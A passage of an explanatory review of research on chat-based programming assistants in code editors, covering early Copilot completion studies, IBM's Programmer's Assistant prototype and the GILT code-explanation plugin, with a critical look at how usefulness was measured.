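# Chat-based programming assistants inside code editors: what developers find useful beyond code completion

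## Chat and completion in a code editor, and how usefulness is measured

A chat-based programming assistant is a language model that developers can talk to in ordinary language, for as many turns as they like, in a panel beside the code. They use it to explain code, track down bugs, write tests, plan changes and learn unfamiliar libraries. Code completion, an older kind of help, proposes code at the cursor as the developer types. Since 2022 researchers have been studying what chat adds to completion, and they have had to work out what would count as evidence.

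Chat and completion both work inside an integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which developers write, run and debug code. A typical IDE lists the project's files at the side, with the open file in the middle and a terminal for typed commands underneath. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is one of the best known, and JetBrains sells several others. Much of the research concerns GitHub Copilot. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, released it in June 2021 as a completion tool and added chat later.

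### How completion works

IDEs offered a simple form of completion long before language models. When a developer types the name of an object and a dot, a drop-down list shows the names that could validly follow. Most people still meant this by "completion" when *Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 599 professionals. 96% used the completion built into their IDE, and only about 13% had used Copilot. They mostly used completion for single names and calls to library functions. Only 36% found the existing tools satisfying.

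Copilot can propose whole lines and blocks of code. According to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, the plug-in sends a language model the code around the cursor and snippets from other open tabs. The model returns code that plausibly belongs at that spot, and the editor displays it in a different style from the existing code. The suggestion enters the file only if the developer accepts it.

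In an example from the VS Code documentation, a developer writes a comment asking for the sum of the numbers in an array, with 0 for an empty array, then types the first line of a function called `sumNumbers` and pauses. Dimmed text suggesting a function body appears at the cursor. The developer can press Tab to accept it, Escape to dismiss it, or another shortcut to accept only the next word, or can ignore it and keep typing. Newer versions also suggest edits elsewhere in the file, such as in code that calls a function to which the developer has just added a parameter.

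The developer can steer all this by writing comments, but cannot ask a question and get an answer in words.

### How chat works

In chat the developer opens the panel, types a message and presses Enter. The message is only one part of what reaches the model. The rest is context, meaning the code, files and earlier messages that the editor sends along with a request. VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* lists seven ingredients of a single prompt:

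- built-in instructions that govern the assistant's behaviour
- the user's or project's own standing instructions, such as coding conventions
- the message itself
- the earlier turns of the conversation
- information from the editor, such as the active file or the selected code
- files and other sources that the developer has attached by name
- the output of any tools, such as a search through the code

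Tabnine, a competing assistant, uses a similar mix of question, selected code, open file and chat history.

The editor has to reassemble this bundle every time because the model has only the current request to work from. If a developer asks for a function and then writes "now make it handle empty lists", the model can interpret the second message only because the editor has sent the first exchange again. The context window limits how much one request can hold. When a conversation gets close to that limit, VS Code replaces the older turns with a summary, which can lose details. So a chat answer can be poor because the model is weak or because the relevant file never went into the prompt, and a developer can't easily tell which from the answer.

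The assistant replies with text that contains blocks of code. In the simplest setup, the developer moves the code into the file, using buttons that GitHub puts beside a code block to copy it, insert it or preview the result. More recent versions edit the project's files directly, and VS Code's *Work with chat messages and responses* describes a list of pending changes that the developer can keep or undo individually.

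An agent is an assistant that plans and carries out several steps itself, such as editing files and running commands. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, until it finishes the task or the developer stops it. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat treats the agent as a mode of the chat panel, which is one reason studies of "chat" from 2023 and 2026 can be about quite different things.

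### What the completion studies found

The three studies that follow date from 2022 and tested Copilot when it ran on Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model. Their numbers are out of date, since current models make far fewer of the mistakes that slowed people down. Their findings about where completion stops being useful still hold.

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers, most of them academics, use Copilot on tasks in four languages. They started without a hypothesis, tagged recordings of what people did and said, and developed categories until new sessions revealed nothing unexpected. They found two modes of use. In *acceleration*, the programmer knows what to write next and uses short suggestions to write it faster, often deciding whether to accept one in a fraction of a second. Long suggestions disrupt this mode. One participant looked at a 16-line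 suggestion for four seconds before saying "Oh God, no", and three had turned Copilot off before the study, partly because it distracted them.

In *exploration* the programmer doesn't know how to proceed. Participants slowed down, described what they wanted in a comment, opened a side pane with up to ten alternative suggestions, read the code carefully and looked things up in the documentation. Comments made up 57.2% of prompting in exploration and 13.1% in acceleration. Participants spent 248.6 minutes exploring and 104.7 accelerating, partly because the researchers had built tasks around unfamiliar libraries.

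During exploration, participants seemed to be trying to hold a conversation with a tool without a chat interface. Fifteen of the 20 wrote comments addressed to Copilot. They reworded the comments when the suggestions were off, and several deleted them afterwards because comments written to prompt code were clutter in the finished file. Two participants told Barke and colleagues that they wanted to ask questions without their own code attached, as they would on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

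*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) compared Copilot with Intellisense, VS Code's ordinary drop-down completion. Its 24 participants, all but one of them students, each did one short Python task with each tool, with a limit of 20 minutes per task and free use of the web. Of the 24, 19 preferred Copilot and 23 called it more helpful. They rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16 out of 7, against 4.45 for Intellisense.

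Copilot users took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds and Intellisense users 10 minutes 23 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). Copilot users failed five tasks and Intellisense users failed two, which was also not a significant difference. The averages exclude failed sessions, which favors Copilot because its users failed more often. Recalculating from the individual times, with each failure counted as the full 20 minutes, puts both averages between eleven and a half and twelve minutes.

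With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, so it is weak evidence that Copilot saved no time, but it is better evidence of where the time went. Three of the five failures began with incorrect code from Copilot that participants could not fix. One person accepted a text-matching pattern for extracting links from a web page, a poor method for that job, and was still fixing it when time ran out. Twelve participants found the generated code hard to understand and change. Copilot could not explain the code it had written, which is the gap a chat panel would most obviously fill.

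*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) studied usefulness with logs from everyday work. The researchers, who worked at GitHub, emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with twelve statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score for perceived productivity. They then looked for the measure in the logs that best predicted this score.

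Acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that a developer accepts, was the measure most closely related to how productive developers felt, ahead of finer measures of whether the accepted code survived. The average user in the sample saw 1,872 suggestions, accepted 504 and still had 241 of them unchanged ten minutes later, but the share that survived was almost unrelated to perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues interpret this to mean that a suggestion can be useful as something to rework, even if little of it remains. They liken inline suggestions to a conversation with a chatbot, in which each edit by the developer is a reply.

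Acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with felt productivity, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. The sample is large enough to show that the link is real, but acceptance rate is a poor guide to how productive any one developer feels. The survey probably overrepresented satisfied users, since respondents accepted slightly more suggestions than users at large.

By this point the case for trying chat was fairly clear, and a laboratory prototype called the Programmer's Assistant had put a chat window beside the code in the same year. However, Sergeyuk, Titov and Izadi (2024) reviewed 36 papers in *In-IDE Human-AI Experience in the Era of Large Language Models* and argued that a typed conversation is sometimes the wrong interface. Documenting a function, for example, needs only a menu button.

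### How researchers measure usefulness

Measures of a tool's usefulness cover either perceived utility, meaning how useful people say it is, or measured performance, meaning results others can observe, such as tasks finished, time taken and test scores.

The simplest way to measure perceived utility is with a rating scale, like the seven-point helpfulness question above. Ratings are easy to collect and capture benefits that task times don't, such as relief from tedium. They are also sensitive to novelty and to participants guessing what the researcher hopes to hear.

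Two standard questionnaires recur in the later studies. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) dates from 1989 work by the information-systems researcher Fred Davis. People rate statements about a tool's *perceived usefulness* (whether it would improve their work) and *perceived ease of use* (whether it is free of effort), on the theory that the two together predict adoption. A high score therefore shows that people expect to benefit, but not that they did. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task feels to the person doing it. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them by how much each mattered for the task. A chat assistant might plausibly lower frustration while raising mental demand, because reading generated code is work, and a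 single averaged score would hide that.

Laboratory studies usually measure performance by whether participants complete a task, how correct the result is and how long it takes. Time is the most persuasive of these measures and the easiest to get wrong. Programmers differ enormously in speed, so small samples give noisy averages, and researchers have to decide how to treat participants who never finish. Laboratory tasks are also short and self-contained, whereas a lot of real work consists of finding one's way around a large codebase.

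Logs from real use avoid that problem, but the acceptance rates they record depend on more than the quality of the suggestions. Copilot's rate was 27% in Ziegler and colleagues' data, while the 21 participants in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) accepted 34.0% of the 1,024 suggestions they saw. Among American users, the rate was 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. A company can also push the number up without helping developers. Ziegler and colleagues point out that cutting each suggestion in two would turn one acceptance into two, and they advise against relying on the rate alone. GitHub still tracks it when testing new models, along with the quality of edits and whether users stay.

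Chat has no suggestion at the cursor to accept, so the nearest equivalent to completion's acceptance rate is a copy rate, which measures how often developers copy or insert code from the answers. This works for a request like "write me a function" but not for a question like "why does this crash?", where a good explanation may leave nothing to copy. A developer who reads the explanation, understands the bug and types a one-line fix is counted as having got no use out of the assistant. Comparing the two rates is therefore close to meaningless, even though both are percentages.

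An invented example shows how two assessments of a chat assistant's usefulness can differ without either being wrong. Mara has two similar jobs, each to read dates from a file in an unfamiliar format, and each takes her half an hour. On the first she has no assistant, and she spends 15 minutes searching documentation, 10 writing code and 5 testing. On the second she asks a chat assistant and has a complete function in her file after 5 minutes. She spends 10 minutes reading it, because she didn't write it, and another 15 tracing why some dates are a day off to a time-zone assumption in the generated code.

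Mara rates the assistant 6 out of 7 because it spared her a search, which she hates, and put something on the screen within minutes. She would use it again, so her TAM score is also high. The log records one answer and one copy, a copy rate of 100%. But she saved no time by the stopwatch. If the questionnaire had asked whether the assistant saved her time, she might well have said yes, because the five minutes it took to produce the function are more vivid to her than the fifteen she spent repairing it. Later trials compare developers' estimates of their own gains with measured times to see how far they differ.

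## The Programmer's Assistant: 42 people try a chat window beside their code

In 2022 five researchers at IBM put a chat window next to a code editor and invited colleagues to try it. *The Programmer's Assistant* (Ross, Martinez et al., 2023) examined whether programmers would value talking with a language model about their code, at a time when Copilot only offered suggestions. The study finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so its 42 participants were more or less new to the idea, and later researchers could not easily find people like that.

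The researchers expected a cool reception because potential users had reacted uniformly negatively to mock-ups of an editor with a built-in chatbot. Based on their past experience with chatbots, these people doubted that one could have any useful knowledge of programming. So the team built a working version to see whether it would change their minds.

### An idea from the 1970s

The prototype's ancestor, in both name and purpose, was the Programmer's Apprentice. Charles Rich, Richard Waters and Howard Shrobe proposed it at MIT's AI Laboratory in the early 1970s as a program to help people write, debug and maintain software. *Overview of the Programmer's Apprentice* (Rich, Shrobe and Waters, 1979) proposes that the programmer do the difficult parts of the work while the apprentice, like a junior partner, keeps track of details and criticises.

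The apprentice was to get its knowledge from a library of "clichés", the group's word for standard programming patterns, such as adding up the items in a list. The researchers wrote these in a formal notation called the plan calculus, which describes a piece of a program by what must hold before and after it runs and by how data and control flow between its parts. Because the notation ignores the wording of the code, a system could recognise the same cliché in two programs that look different and reuse an explanation, worked out in advance, of why it works. According to *The Programmer's Apprentice Project* (Rich and Waters, 1987), the larger goal was a theory of how expert programmers analyse, write and explain programs.

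In *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, Shrobe, Katz and Davis (2015) judged the Programmer's Apprentice project an intellectual success that never produced a practical assistant. The project showed that routine software consists largely of clichés and that a program can find them in source code. They then built a small new prototype that took spoken English and sketches. In their demonstration, a user draws an arrow from an imaging sensor to a disk drive, and the prototype flags a mismatch because the sensor produces arrays of pixels and the drive takes sequences of bytes. Later it prompts the user to explain why she wants to process the image row by row, and stores her reason for future maintainers.

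Ross and colleagues regard their own system as a successor to this project, since it supplies the free conversation in English that the original apprentice lacked. People had to enter the apprentice's knowledge by hand, and it could object to the disk drive only because somebody had entered what disk drives accept. IBM's prototype instead used Codex, the model behind Copilot at the time, which had learned programming from the code in 54 million public repositories. Codex had much more breadth, but it lacked the apprentice's basis for being right because it produces text that is likely to come next instead of drawing conclusions from stored facts.

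### Turning Codex into a conversation partner

Codex was a model for continuing text, not a chat model. To make it converse, the researchers wrote the beginning of a script between a user and a programming assistant named Socrates, and had Codex write Socrates' next line.

Like later chat panels, the program assembled a new prompt for every message. Each prompt began with a fixed introduction that described Socrates and gave several sample exchanges, followed by the conversation so far, the new message, and the name Socrates as a cue. Codex wrote the reply, and a stop signal ended its output before it could write the user's next line.

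The sample exchanges showed Codex how to respond. In one, the user asks for code that checks whether a string is a palindrome and then asks how it works. In another, Socrates writes and documents a factorial function. The last contains a faulty loop and a correct diagnosis of the fault. From these samples, Codex learned to mark where code begins and ends, so that the window could display it separately. It also did things that none of the samples contained, such as writing unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a function returns what it should.

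*A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona*, by Ross, Muller and colleagues, reports that the researchers revised the description of Socrates by trial and error. The first version called Socrates simply an expert. When asked whether it knew how to reverse a string in Python, it might answer only "Yes". Adding the words "eager and helpful" made it more forthcoming. It also stated wrong answers without hedging and sometimes did not revise them when the user objected, so the researchers added "humble" and rewrote the sample replies to sound unsure. A further instruction stopped it from quizzing users after answering their questions.

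The researchers wrote the prompt to make the assistant sound unsure, with phrases such as "I think," so that people would not accept its answers uncritically. This tone did not depend on how likely an answer was to be right, because the researchers did not use the probabilities that Codex assigned to its output.

The program added code to a participant's message only if they had just selected it in the editor. If someone asked "what does this do?" with nothing selected, Codex did not have the code they were asking about.

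The model's memory was also limited, because the prompt and the reply together had to fit into 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or roughly 3,000 English words. When a conversation exceeded that limit, the program dropped the oldest exchanges without notice, though the whole conversation stayed visible on the screen. A participant could scroll up to a function, refer to it, and get an answer from a model that no longer had that code in its prompt.

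Finally, participants could not run, test or debug code, and the editor did not check syntax. Ross and colleagues left these features out so that participants would concentrate on the conversation and not on getting code to work.

Participants had two buttons for dealing with bad answers. "Try again" deleted the last reply and asked Codex for another at a higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more varied. "Start over" cleared the conversation from the prompt, which helped when Codex got stuck on an earlier topic. The assistant did not edit participants' files, so they had to copy and paste any code. It also never started a conversation, because prospective users had worried that it would criticise unfinished work or distract them.

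### A conversation about Fibonacci numbers

Ross and colleagues print a sample conversation that shows what this design made possible. The user asks how to get a list of the keys in a Python dictionary, a structure that stores values under names. Socrates replies, "I think you would do something like this", and gives one line, `list(my_dict.keys())`. The user then asks, "What if I just wanted to iterate over them?" "Them" refers to the keys from the previous question, and Socrates replies with the first line of a loop over those keys.

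Next the user asks for a function that returns the nth number in the Fibonacci sequence, which runs 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, with each number the sum of the two before it. Socrates writes a recursive function, meaning one that calls itself. It returns 0 when n is 0, 1 when n is 1, and `fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)` otherwise. When the user asks how this works, Socrates explains that the function implements the rule that defines the sequence. The explanation is correct but thin, and a beginner might also want to know that the two special cases stop the function from calling itself forever.

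The user asks whether it can be done without recursion. Socrates writes a loop that starts with the numbers 0 and 1, and on each pass replaces the first with the second and the second with their sum. After five passes the first number is 5, the correct value for n = 5. Finally, the user asks "Which version is better?" and Socrates answers that the recursive one is more elegant and the loop more efficient.

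That is a reasonable assessment, but it understates the difference. The recursive function repeatedly recalculates the same small values, so it needs about 2.7 million calls for the 30th number and about 40 billion for the 50th. The loop needs 30 passes for the 30th number and 50 for the 50th. Socrates didn't mention this, and the user didn't ask about it.

Four of the six requests in this conversation make sense only with the earlier turns. A Copilot user in 2022 could have got both functions by writing comments, but would have had no good place to ask which was better.

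The companion paper on the prompt includes a second conversation, in which the user gets a bad answer fixed by chatting. The user asks for a queue, a structure in which the first item in is the first one out, with three operations named `enqueue`, `dequeue` and `peek`. The code lacks `peek`. When the user points this out, Socrates apologises and adds it. The user then asks what happens when the queue is empty, learns that removing an item will cause an error, and asks for protection against that, which the third version has. The fixes took only a few short messages. They were possible because the user knew how a queue should behave and, having listed three operations, could see that one was missing.

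### Four challenges and three surveys

Ross and colleagues advertised inside IBM for people to try a conversational programming assistant, and 140 volunteered. The researchers chose participants for a range of experience and a balance of men and women, and stopped at 42, when they were no longer learning anything new from the sessions. Nineteen were software engineers and twelve were researchers or scientists. The rest included software architects, a manager and a marketer. Seventeen had used Python for three years or more, and three did not know it at all.

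Participants worked alone, in their own time, for about an hour, at a rate of $15 an hour. They first went through a tutorial of ten sample interactions and then faced four challenges:

- write a queue class with the three operations above
- write a program that draws a scatter plot of shampoo sales from a data file
- document a function that searches a graph for the cheapest paths
- write a unit test for a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers

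All 42 participants used the assistant, though they didn't have to, and 41 submitted all four solutions. The researchers decided in advance not to measure how good the solutions were or how long they took.

The researchers collected survey responses and conversation logs. One survey screened volunteers, a second asked about their expectations before the session, and a third asked about the experience afterwards. The logs held 1,699 exchanges, each consisting of a message and its reply. Excluding the tutorial, there were 968, or about 23 per person. The researchers labelled these by hand according to what the participant wanted and what the assistant returned. Two of them labelled the same tenth of the data as a check and agreed reasonably well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

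### What participants did and what they thought

Before the session, participants rated six expectations on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a great deal"): that the assistant would be easy to use, be enjoyable to use, understand their requests, give good answers, help them write better code, and help them write code faster. The average rating was 3.0 before the session and 3.6 afterwards. Thirty-two of the 42 participants gave higher ratings afterwards, and the overall increase was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

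Ross and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they describe it as skeptics being won over. An average of 3.0 on this scale means "somewhat", so these volunteers were already fairly hopeful, regardless of how the people who saw the mock-ups felt. The survey before the session asked for expectations "based on your past experience using chatbots", which in 2022 mostly meant systems that followed scripted dialogues. The rise from 3.0 to 3.6 therefore shows that Codex with a good prompt was a better conversation partner than those systems, but not much about whether Codex made programming easier.

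Participants gave 8.6 out of 10 when asked how valuable the assistant would be in their favorite development environment. The rating did not depend on how well they knew Python. Many participants asked when they could have the assistant.

Of the 968 messages in the transcripts, 910 were requests for help with a task. The researchers judged Socrates's reply correct and complete in 80.2% of cases, wrong in 9.6%, and correct but incomplete in 4.4%. In most of the remainder, Socrates either misunderstood the request or claimed not to know the answer. On average, each participant received about four unsatisfactory replies. One participant thought it made mistakes too often to be practical, and another noted that its information about the latest Python version was out of date. Several others were content to fix small errors themselves.

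The challenges were also ones that Codex should handle well, since queues and greatest common divisors are common in programming courses and public code. One participant suspected that the researchers had picked tasks to suit the assistant, though he added that it had handled his other questions too. Current models would make far fewer of these mistakes, so the 80.2% mostly reflects when the study was done.

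The main evidence for conversation is that 42% of the requests could be interpreted correctly only with the earlier turns. This measures behavior rather than opinion, and it fits the Fibonacci example. But the tutorial had shown participants that the assistant could handle follow-up questions, and people who have a chat window tend to chat. The 42% therefore shows that participants used the feature freely, but not whether they would have done worse without it. Most participants thought they would have, with 69% saying the tool would lose value if it worked more like a search box, with no conversational context, and 83% rating follow-up questions as somewhat or very important.

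Participants selected relevant code in the editor for 24.9% of their requests. In 20 cases they sent a selection by mistake, in 12 they forgot to select code that the question needed, and in 16 they pasted the code into the chat by hand. They used the recovery buttons less. Fourteen people pressed "try again", 63 times in total, and only five ever started over.

Some participants gave Socrates the whole text of a challenge and then improved on its answer, while others broke the challenge into pieces and asked about each. Participants' experience with Python did not predict which approach they took, but it affected what they asked. Beginners asked things like what a unit test is, while a participant with more than three years of Python asked for a Runge-Kutta method (a standard technique for solving differential equations) with adaptive time steps.

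Participants mostly said the assistant was good for small tasks, such as recalling a function's name or the order of its arguments, explaining what a piece of code does, and writing short self-contained algorithms. Several also mentioned writing documentation and tests, although one found its documentation poor. People returning to a language after a break or wanting to learn Python thought it would help them get started faster. One participant worried that new developers who relied on it would never read the reference material and so would miss what they might have discovered there.

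Most participants did larger work in their jobs than the study's challenges, and at least one said so. He wanted help integrating, refactoring and extending an existing system, which was the work he did most often, but neither the prototype nor the challenges covered it. More than three quarters of participants thought the assistant would be more useful if it volunteered suggestions, an idea that researchers at JetBrains later tested.

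Not everyone wanted to converse with the assistant. One participant found it tedious to ask politely how to document some code and instead typed "Document this code." In the survey, 80.9% of respondents saw the assistant as a tool "a great deal," while 14.3% saw it as a colleague to that degree. Yet 20 of the 42 participants thanked it, greeted it or made small talk at least once, and one of them congratulated it and its makers before saying goodbye.

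### Trusting code that nobody could run

Participants could judge whether an answer worked only from what they already knew, which makes the high ratings harder to interpret. In the invented case, Mara spent half her time with the assistant tracing an error in code it had given her. The IBM study did not include that kind of debugging. Participants handed in their solutions when they felt done, and rated the assistant without having seen its code fail.

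Many participants raised the problem of over-reliance themselves. One worried that she would overlook a hidden bug because she had not written the code, especially if the assistant had also written the tests. Ross and colleagues also saw over-reliance in the logs, where some participants accepted answers that were clearly wrong or incomplete, but they don't report how many did so.

The humble wording did not prevent it, although a later experiment found that hedging can make people much more careful. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people trivia questions about the capitals of obscure countries. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When those words expressed doubt, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's", about 90% chose to look the answer up. When they expressed confidence or made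 a plain statement, nearly 90% relied on the AI.

The IBM participants had a complete answer in front of them, unlike the trivia players. Checking the code whenever Socrates hedged would also have meant checking a lot of correct code, because about four in five answers were right. Hedges help people choose what to check only if they appear more often on wrong answers, and nothing in the prompt made that happen.

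Ross and colleagues suggest that users could ask for explanations to decide how far to trust an answer, and they describe one participant who did. She asked Socrates what a unit test was, asked it for a test of the greatest common divisor function, and then asked what that function did. When she asked whether the test was good and why, Socrates answered that it covered the cases where the two numbers are equal, where the first is larger, and where the second is larger.

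Checked by hand, all four of the test's expected results are correct, and the test covers the cases that Socrates listed. However, it leaves out zero, which an experienced tester would try first on this function. The participant learned something about unit tests, but the justification came from the same model that wrote the test and had the same gap. An explanation like this helps someone who can then think it through, but it isn't an independent check of the test.

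### Conversation, inline suggestions and search

The final survey asked participants to compare the assistant with web search and, if they had used it, with Copilot. Ross and colleagues sort the three by the way people interact with them. They call Copilot's way *direct manipulation*, because its suggestions land straight in the file the developer is working on, and set it against conversation and search. Each has its advantages:

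| | Conversation (the Programmer's Assistant) | Direct manipulation (Copilot in 2022) | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| How help starts | The developer types a request | Suggestions appear during typing | The developer leaves the editor and types a query |
| What the help takes into account | Earlier messages and any selected code | The code being written | The words of the query |
| Asking a follow-up | Refer back to the last answer | Reword a comment and wait | Search again |
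| Getting code into the file | Copy, paste and perhaps edit | Press a key | Copy, paste and adapt |
| Judging the source | No source given | No source given | Visible page, often with rival answers and comments |

Participants' preferences depended on how they weighed these trade-offs. One liked having to copy code into her file because it gave her a moment to question the answer first. Another found this step a nuisance and thought Copilot was faster. The wait for a reply also bothered some people. It averaged 6.7 seconds, partly because of how the prototype was built.

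The comparison with web search was more one-sided. Seventeen participants found the assistant faster, mostly because it gave one answer that fitted their code instead of a page of results to sift through. A few missed being able to compare several solutions on Stack Overflow, read people's arguments about which was better, and see where an answer came from. One planned to ask the assistant first and go to Stack Overflow or the official documentation if it failed.

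Participants' comments comparing Socrates with Copilot are useful for learning what people notice about chat and completion tools, but for little else. Nobody used Copilot in the study, so participants compared an hour they had just spent with Socrates to what they remembered of Copilot from other tasks and other days. One of those who commented had only seen Copilot in demonstrations. Both tools ran on Codex, which removes the most obvious confounder, but Socrates' prompt included worked examples and instructions that Copilot's did not, so Ross and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that only the user experience differed. A fair comparison requires an experiment that gives people the same tasks with each tool, which other researchers ran later.

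Participants copied 66.3% of the code that Socrates produced, whereas Copilot users in Ziegler and colleagues' study accepted 27% of suggestions. Ross and colleagues compare the two figures and attribute the gap partly to the fact that Copilot's suggestions come unasked. That difference alone makes the figures incomparable. Copilot shows a suggestion whenever its rules find a suitable moment, even when the developer knows exactly what to type, and ignoring it takes almost no effort. Someone who has written a request and waited several seconds for the reply has already decided that they want code.

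The two rates also measure different actions. Accepting a Copilot suggestion inserts code that the developer has already read in place in the file. In the prototype, copying was the only way to get an answer's code into the editor, even to start reworking it there.

### What happened when IBM gave developers an assistant for real

The participants were also IBM employees, invited by IBM researchers to try an IBM prototype. People tend to judge their colleagues' work kindly, and those who answer an advertisement for a programming chatbot are more likely than most to be curious about one.

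In mid-2024 IBM released watsonx Code Assistant to its own developers, offering chat, completion, explanations, documentation and test generation inside VS Code and Eclipse. More than 12,000 developers adopted it. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (Weisz, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) analysed 669 survey responses. Among respondents, 64% said they used the assistant partly because they felt responsible for trying new IBM products, and 60% said their management had recommended it. If IBM developers felt the same duty in 2022, some of the 42 participants may have joined the study or given higher ratings because of it.

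Respondents in 2024 reported modest benefits. On scales from −3 to +3, where 0 meant no effect, they rated the assistant 0.78 for making work easier, 0.66 for improving its quality and 0.57 for making it faster. Weisz and colleagues report that 57.4% felt more effective with it and 42.6% felt less effective, but the second group includes everyone who scored exactly at the midpoint, so some of them felt no difference. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 8.6 out of 10 because the model and questions were different. Still, the participants who spent an hour on four tidy exercises were considerably more enthusiastic than the respondents who had used an assistant for weeks in their ordinary work.

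Two of the four challenges the researchers set in 2022 asked for code, one for documentation and one for a test. The later survey covered developers' own work in 2024, where more of them used the assistant to understand things than to generate code. Over the previous two weeks, 71.9% had used it to explain code and 68.5% to answer general programming questions, compared with 55.6% who had generated code. Only 2 to 4% said they used its output without changes, depending on the type of output, while 23 to 35% used it to learn something new, so measuring how often developers copied its output would have missed most of its use. One respondent said he mainly used it to explain other people's code that he was seeing for the first time and to find out why his own wasn't working.

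## GILT: explaining unfamiliar code inside the editor

Before IBM released its assistant, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Google built GILT (Generation-based Information-support with LLM Technology), a VS Code plugin solely for explaining unfamiliar code. *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2024) compares GILT with web search, in a study run shortly before GitHub opened Copilot's chat to the public in July 2023. Unlike Ross and colleagues, Nam and colleagues measured how much people got done and how much they understood.

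GILT ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. The team had planned to use GPT-4, but it took too long to answer in pilot sessions.

### Buttons and typed questions

A developer selects some lines of code, clicks "AI Explanation" and gets a summary. Three buttons then offer more detail. Each sends the model a prompt that the researchers wrote in advance, and the plugin fills in the name of the library and the calls found in the selected code. The Usage prompt, for instance, asks for a code example that mainly shows those calls. The researchers wanted to help people who don't know a field well enough to ask a good question about it.

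Developers can also type a question, which the plugin sends with the selected code, or with the whole file if nothing is selected. Once the panel shows an answer, the plugin treats a question typed with nothing selected as a follow-up and sends it with the earlier conversation.

| Function | What the developer gets | Average uses per person in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | A summary of the selected code | 4.76 |
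| API button | Details of the library functions that the code calls | 1.24 |
| Concept button | Background ideas from the field, such as geometry | 0.45 |
| Usage button | An example that uses the same library functions | 0.24 |
| Typed question, with code selected | An answer about those lines | 4.12 |
| Typed follow-up | An answer that builds on the conversation | 2.88 |
| Typed question, nothing selected | An answer about the whole file | 1.27 |

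The team left out code-generation features because they wanted to study how people understand code. The model could still include code in its answers, though, and one participant praised how little that code needed changing.

### A bunny on a chair

Thirty-two people each did one task with GILT and another with a search engine, with 20 minutes per task. Nam and colleagues balanced the task order and the pairing of task and tool. Sixteen participants were students. Nam and colleagues call the other 16 professionals, but 13 of those were researchers, two were data scientists and only one was a software engineer.

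Both tasks started from a short working program without comments, written with a library the participants had not used. One program drew circular charts of income and expenses with Bokeh, and the other displayed and moved three-dimensional shapes with Open3D. Each task had four sub-tasks, each needing a small change, from one new value to one new line. The programs already contained every library call the participants needed, so the hard part was working out what the code did.

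In one Open3D sub-task, participants saw a picture of the current scene, a picture of the goal, and the instruction "Make the bunny sit upright on the chair." The researchers avoided the word "transform" because it would have given the answer away. In Open3D, `transform` moves an object by applying the same calculation, set by a grid of numbers, to each of its points. Half a turn around the x-axis, for example, takes a point at (x, y, z) to (x, −y, −z). Someone new to 3D graphics doesn't know this, and a web search for ways to make a bunny sit upright is unlikely to turn it up. With GILT, they could select the unfamiliar line and ask what it does.

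### More sub-tasks completed, but no clear gain in speed or understanding

The researchers counted correct sub-tasks, timed them, and gave a three-question quiz on the library calls after each task. They left out sub-tasks that participants had solved without consulting GILT or a search engine. This makes sense for measuring how much the tools helped, but people may consult a panel beside their code more readily than a browser, in which case the remaining sub-tasks would differ somewhat between the GILT and search conditions.

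Participants completed more sub-tasks with GILT than with search. In a quasi-Poisson regression that controlled for experience with programming, the field and AI tools, the coefficient for using GILT was 0.47 (p < 0.01). Nam and colleagues report this as 0.47 more sub-tasks, which is probably a misreading of their own model. With its usual log link, this kind of regression predicts the logarithm of the expected count, so the coefficient means that participants completed about 1.6 times as many sub-tasks with GILT (e^0.47 ≈ 1.6).

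The usage logs record 66 sub-tasks completed with GILT, or about 2.1 per participant out of a possible four. This is an estimated 1.6 times as many as with search, which implies about 1.3 per participant with search. The difference is roughly three quarters of a sub-task in 20 minutes. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.2.

The other two measures showed no significant change. Participants took nine seconds less per sub-task with GILT, with a standard error of 57 seconds. Their quiz scores were about a third higher, but the uncertainty ranges from a quarter lower to more than double. Each quiz had only three questions, so the study could easily have missed a real gain in understanding. People finished more sub-tasks with GILT without being significantly faster, and one likely explanation is that it mostly helped with sub-tasks that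 people using search never finished.

### Professionals, students and the right words

When the two groups were analysed separately, professionals completed about 1.8 times as many sub-tasks with GILT (coefficient 0.57), a significant gain. Students completed about 1.3 times as many (0.29), which was not significant. This is weak evidence that GILT helps professionals more than students. The coefficients differ by 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.33, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers considered testing it directly but decided they had too few participants.

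The prompts do suggest why students might gain less. One Bokeh sub-task depended on the term "annular wedge", Bokeh's name for a slice of a ring. The term appeared several times in the program, and professionals used it six times in their prompts, but no student used it. Students tended to ask about a "legend", which means something else in Bokeh, or to ask the model which line to change. One participant started with "How to change the position of the bunny to 180 degrees", then replaced the everyday words with `transform` and the bunny's name in the code.

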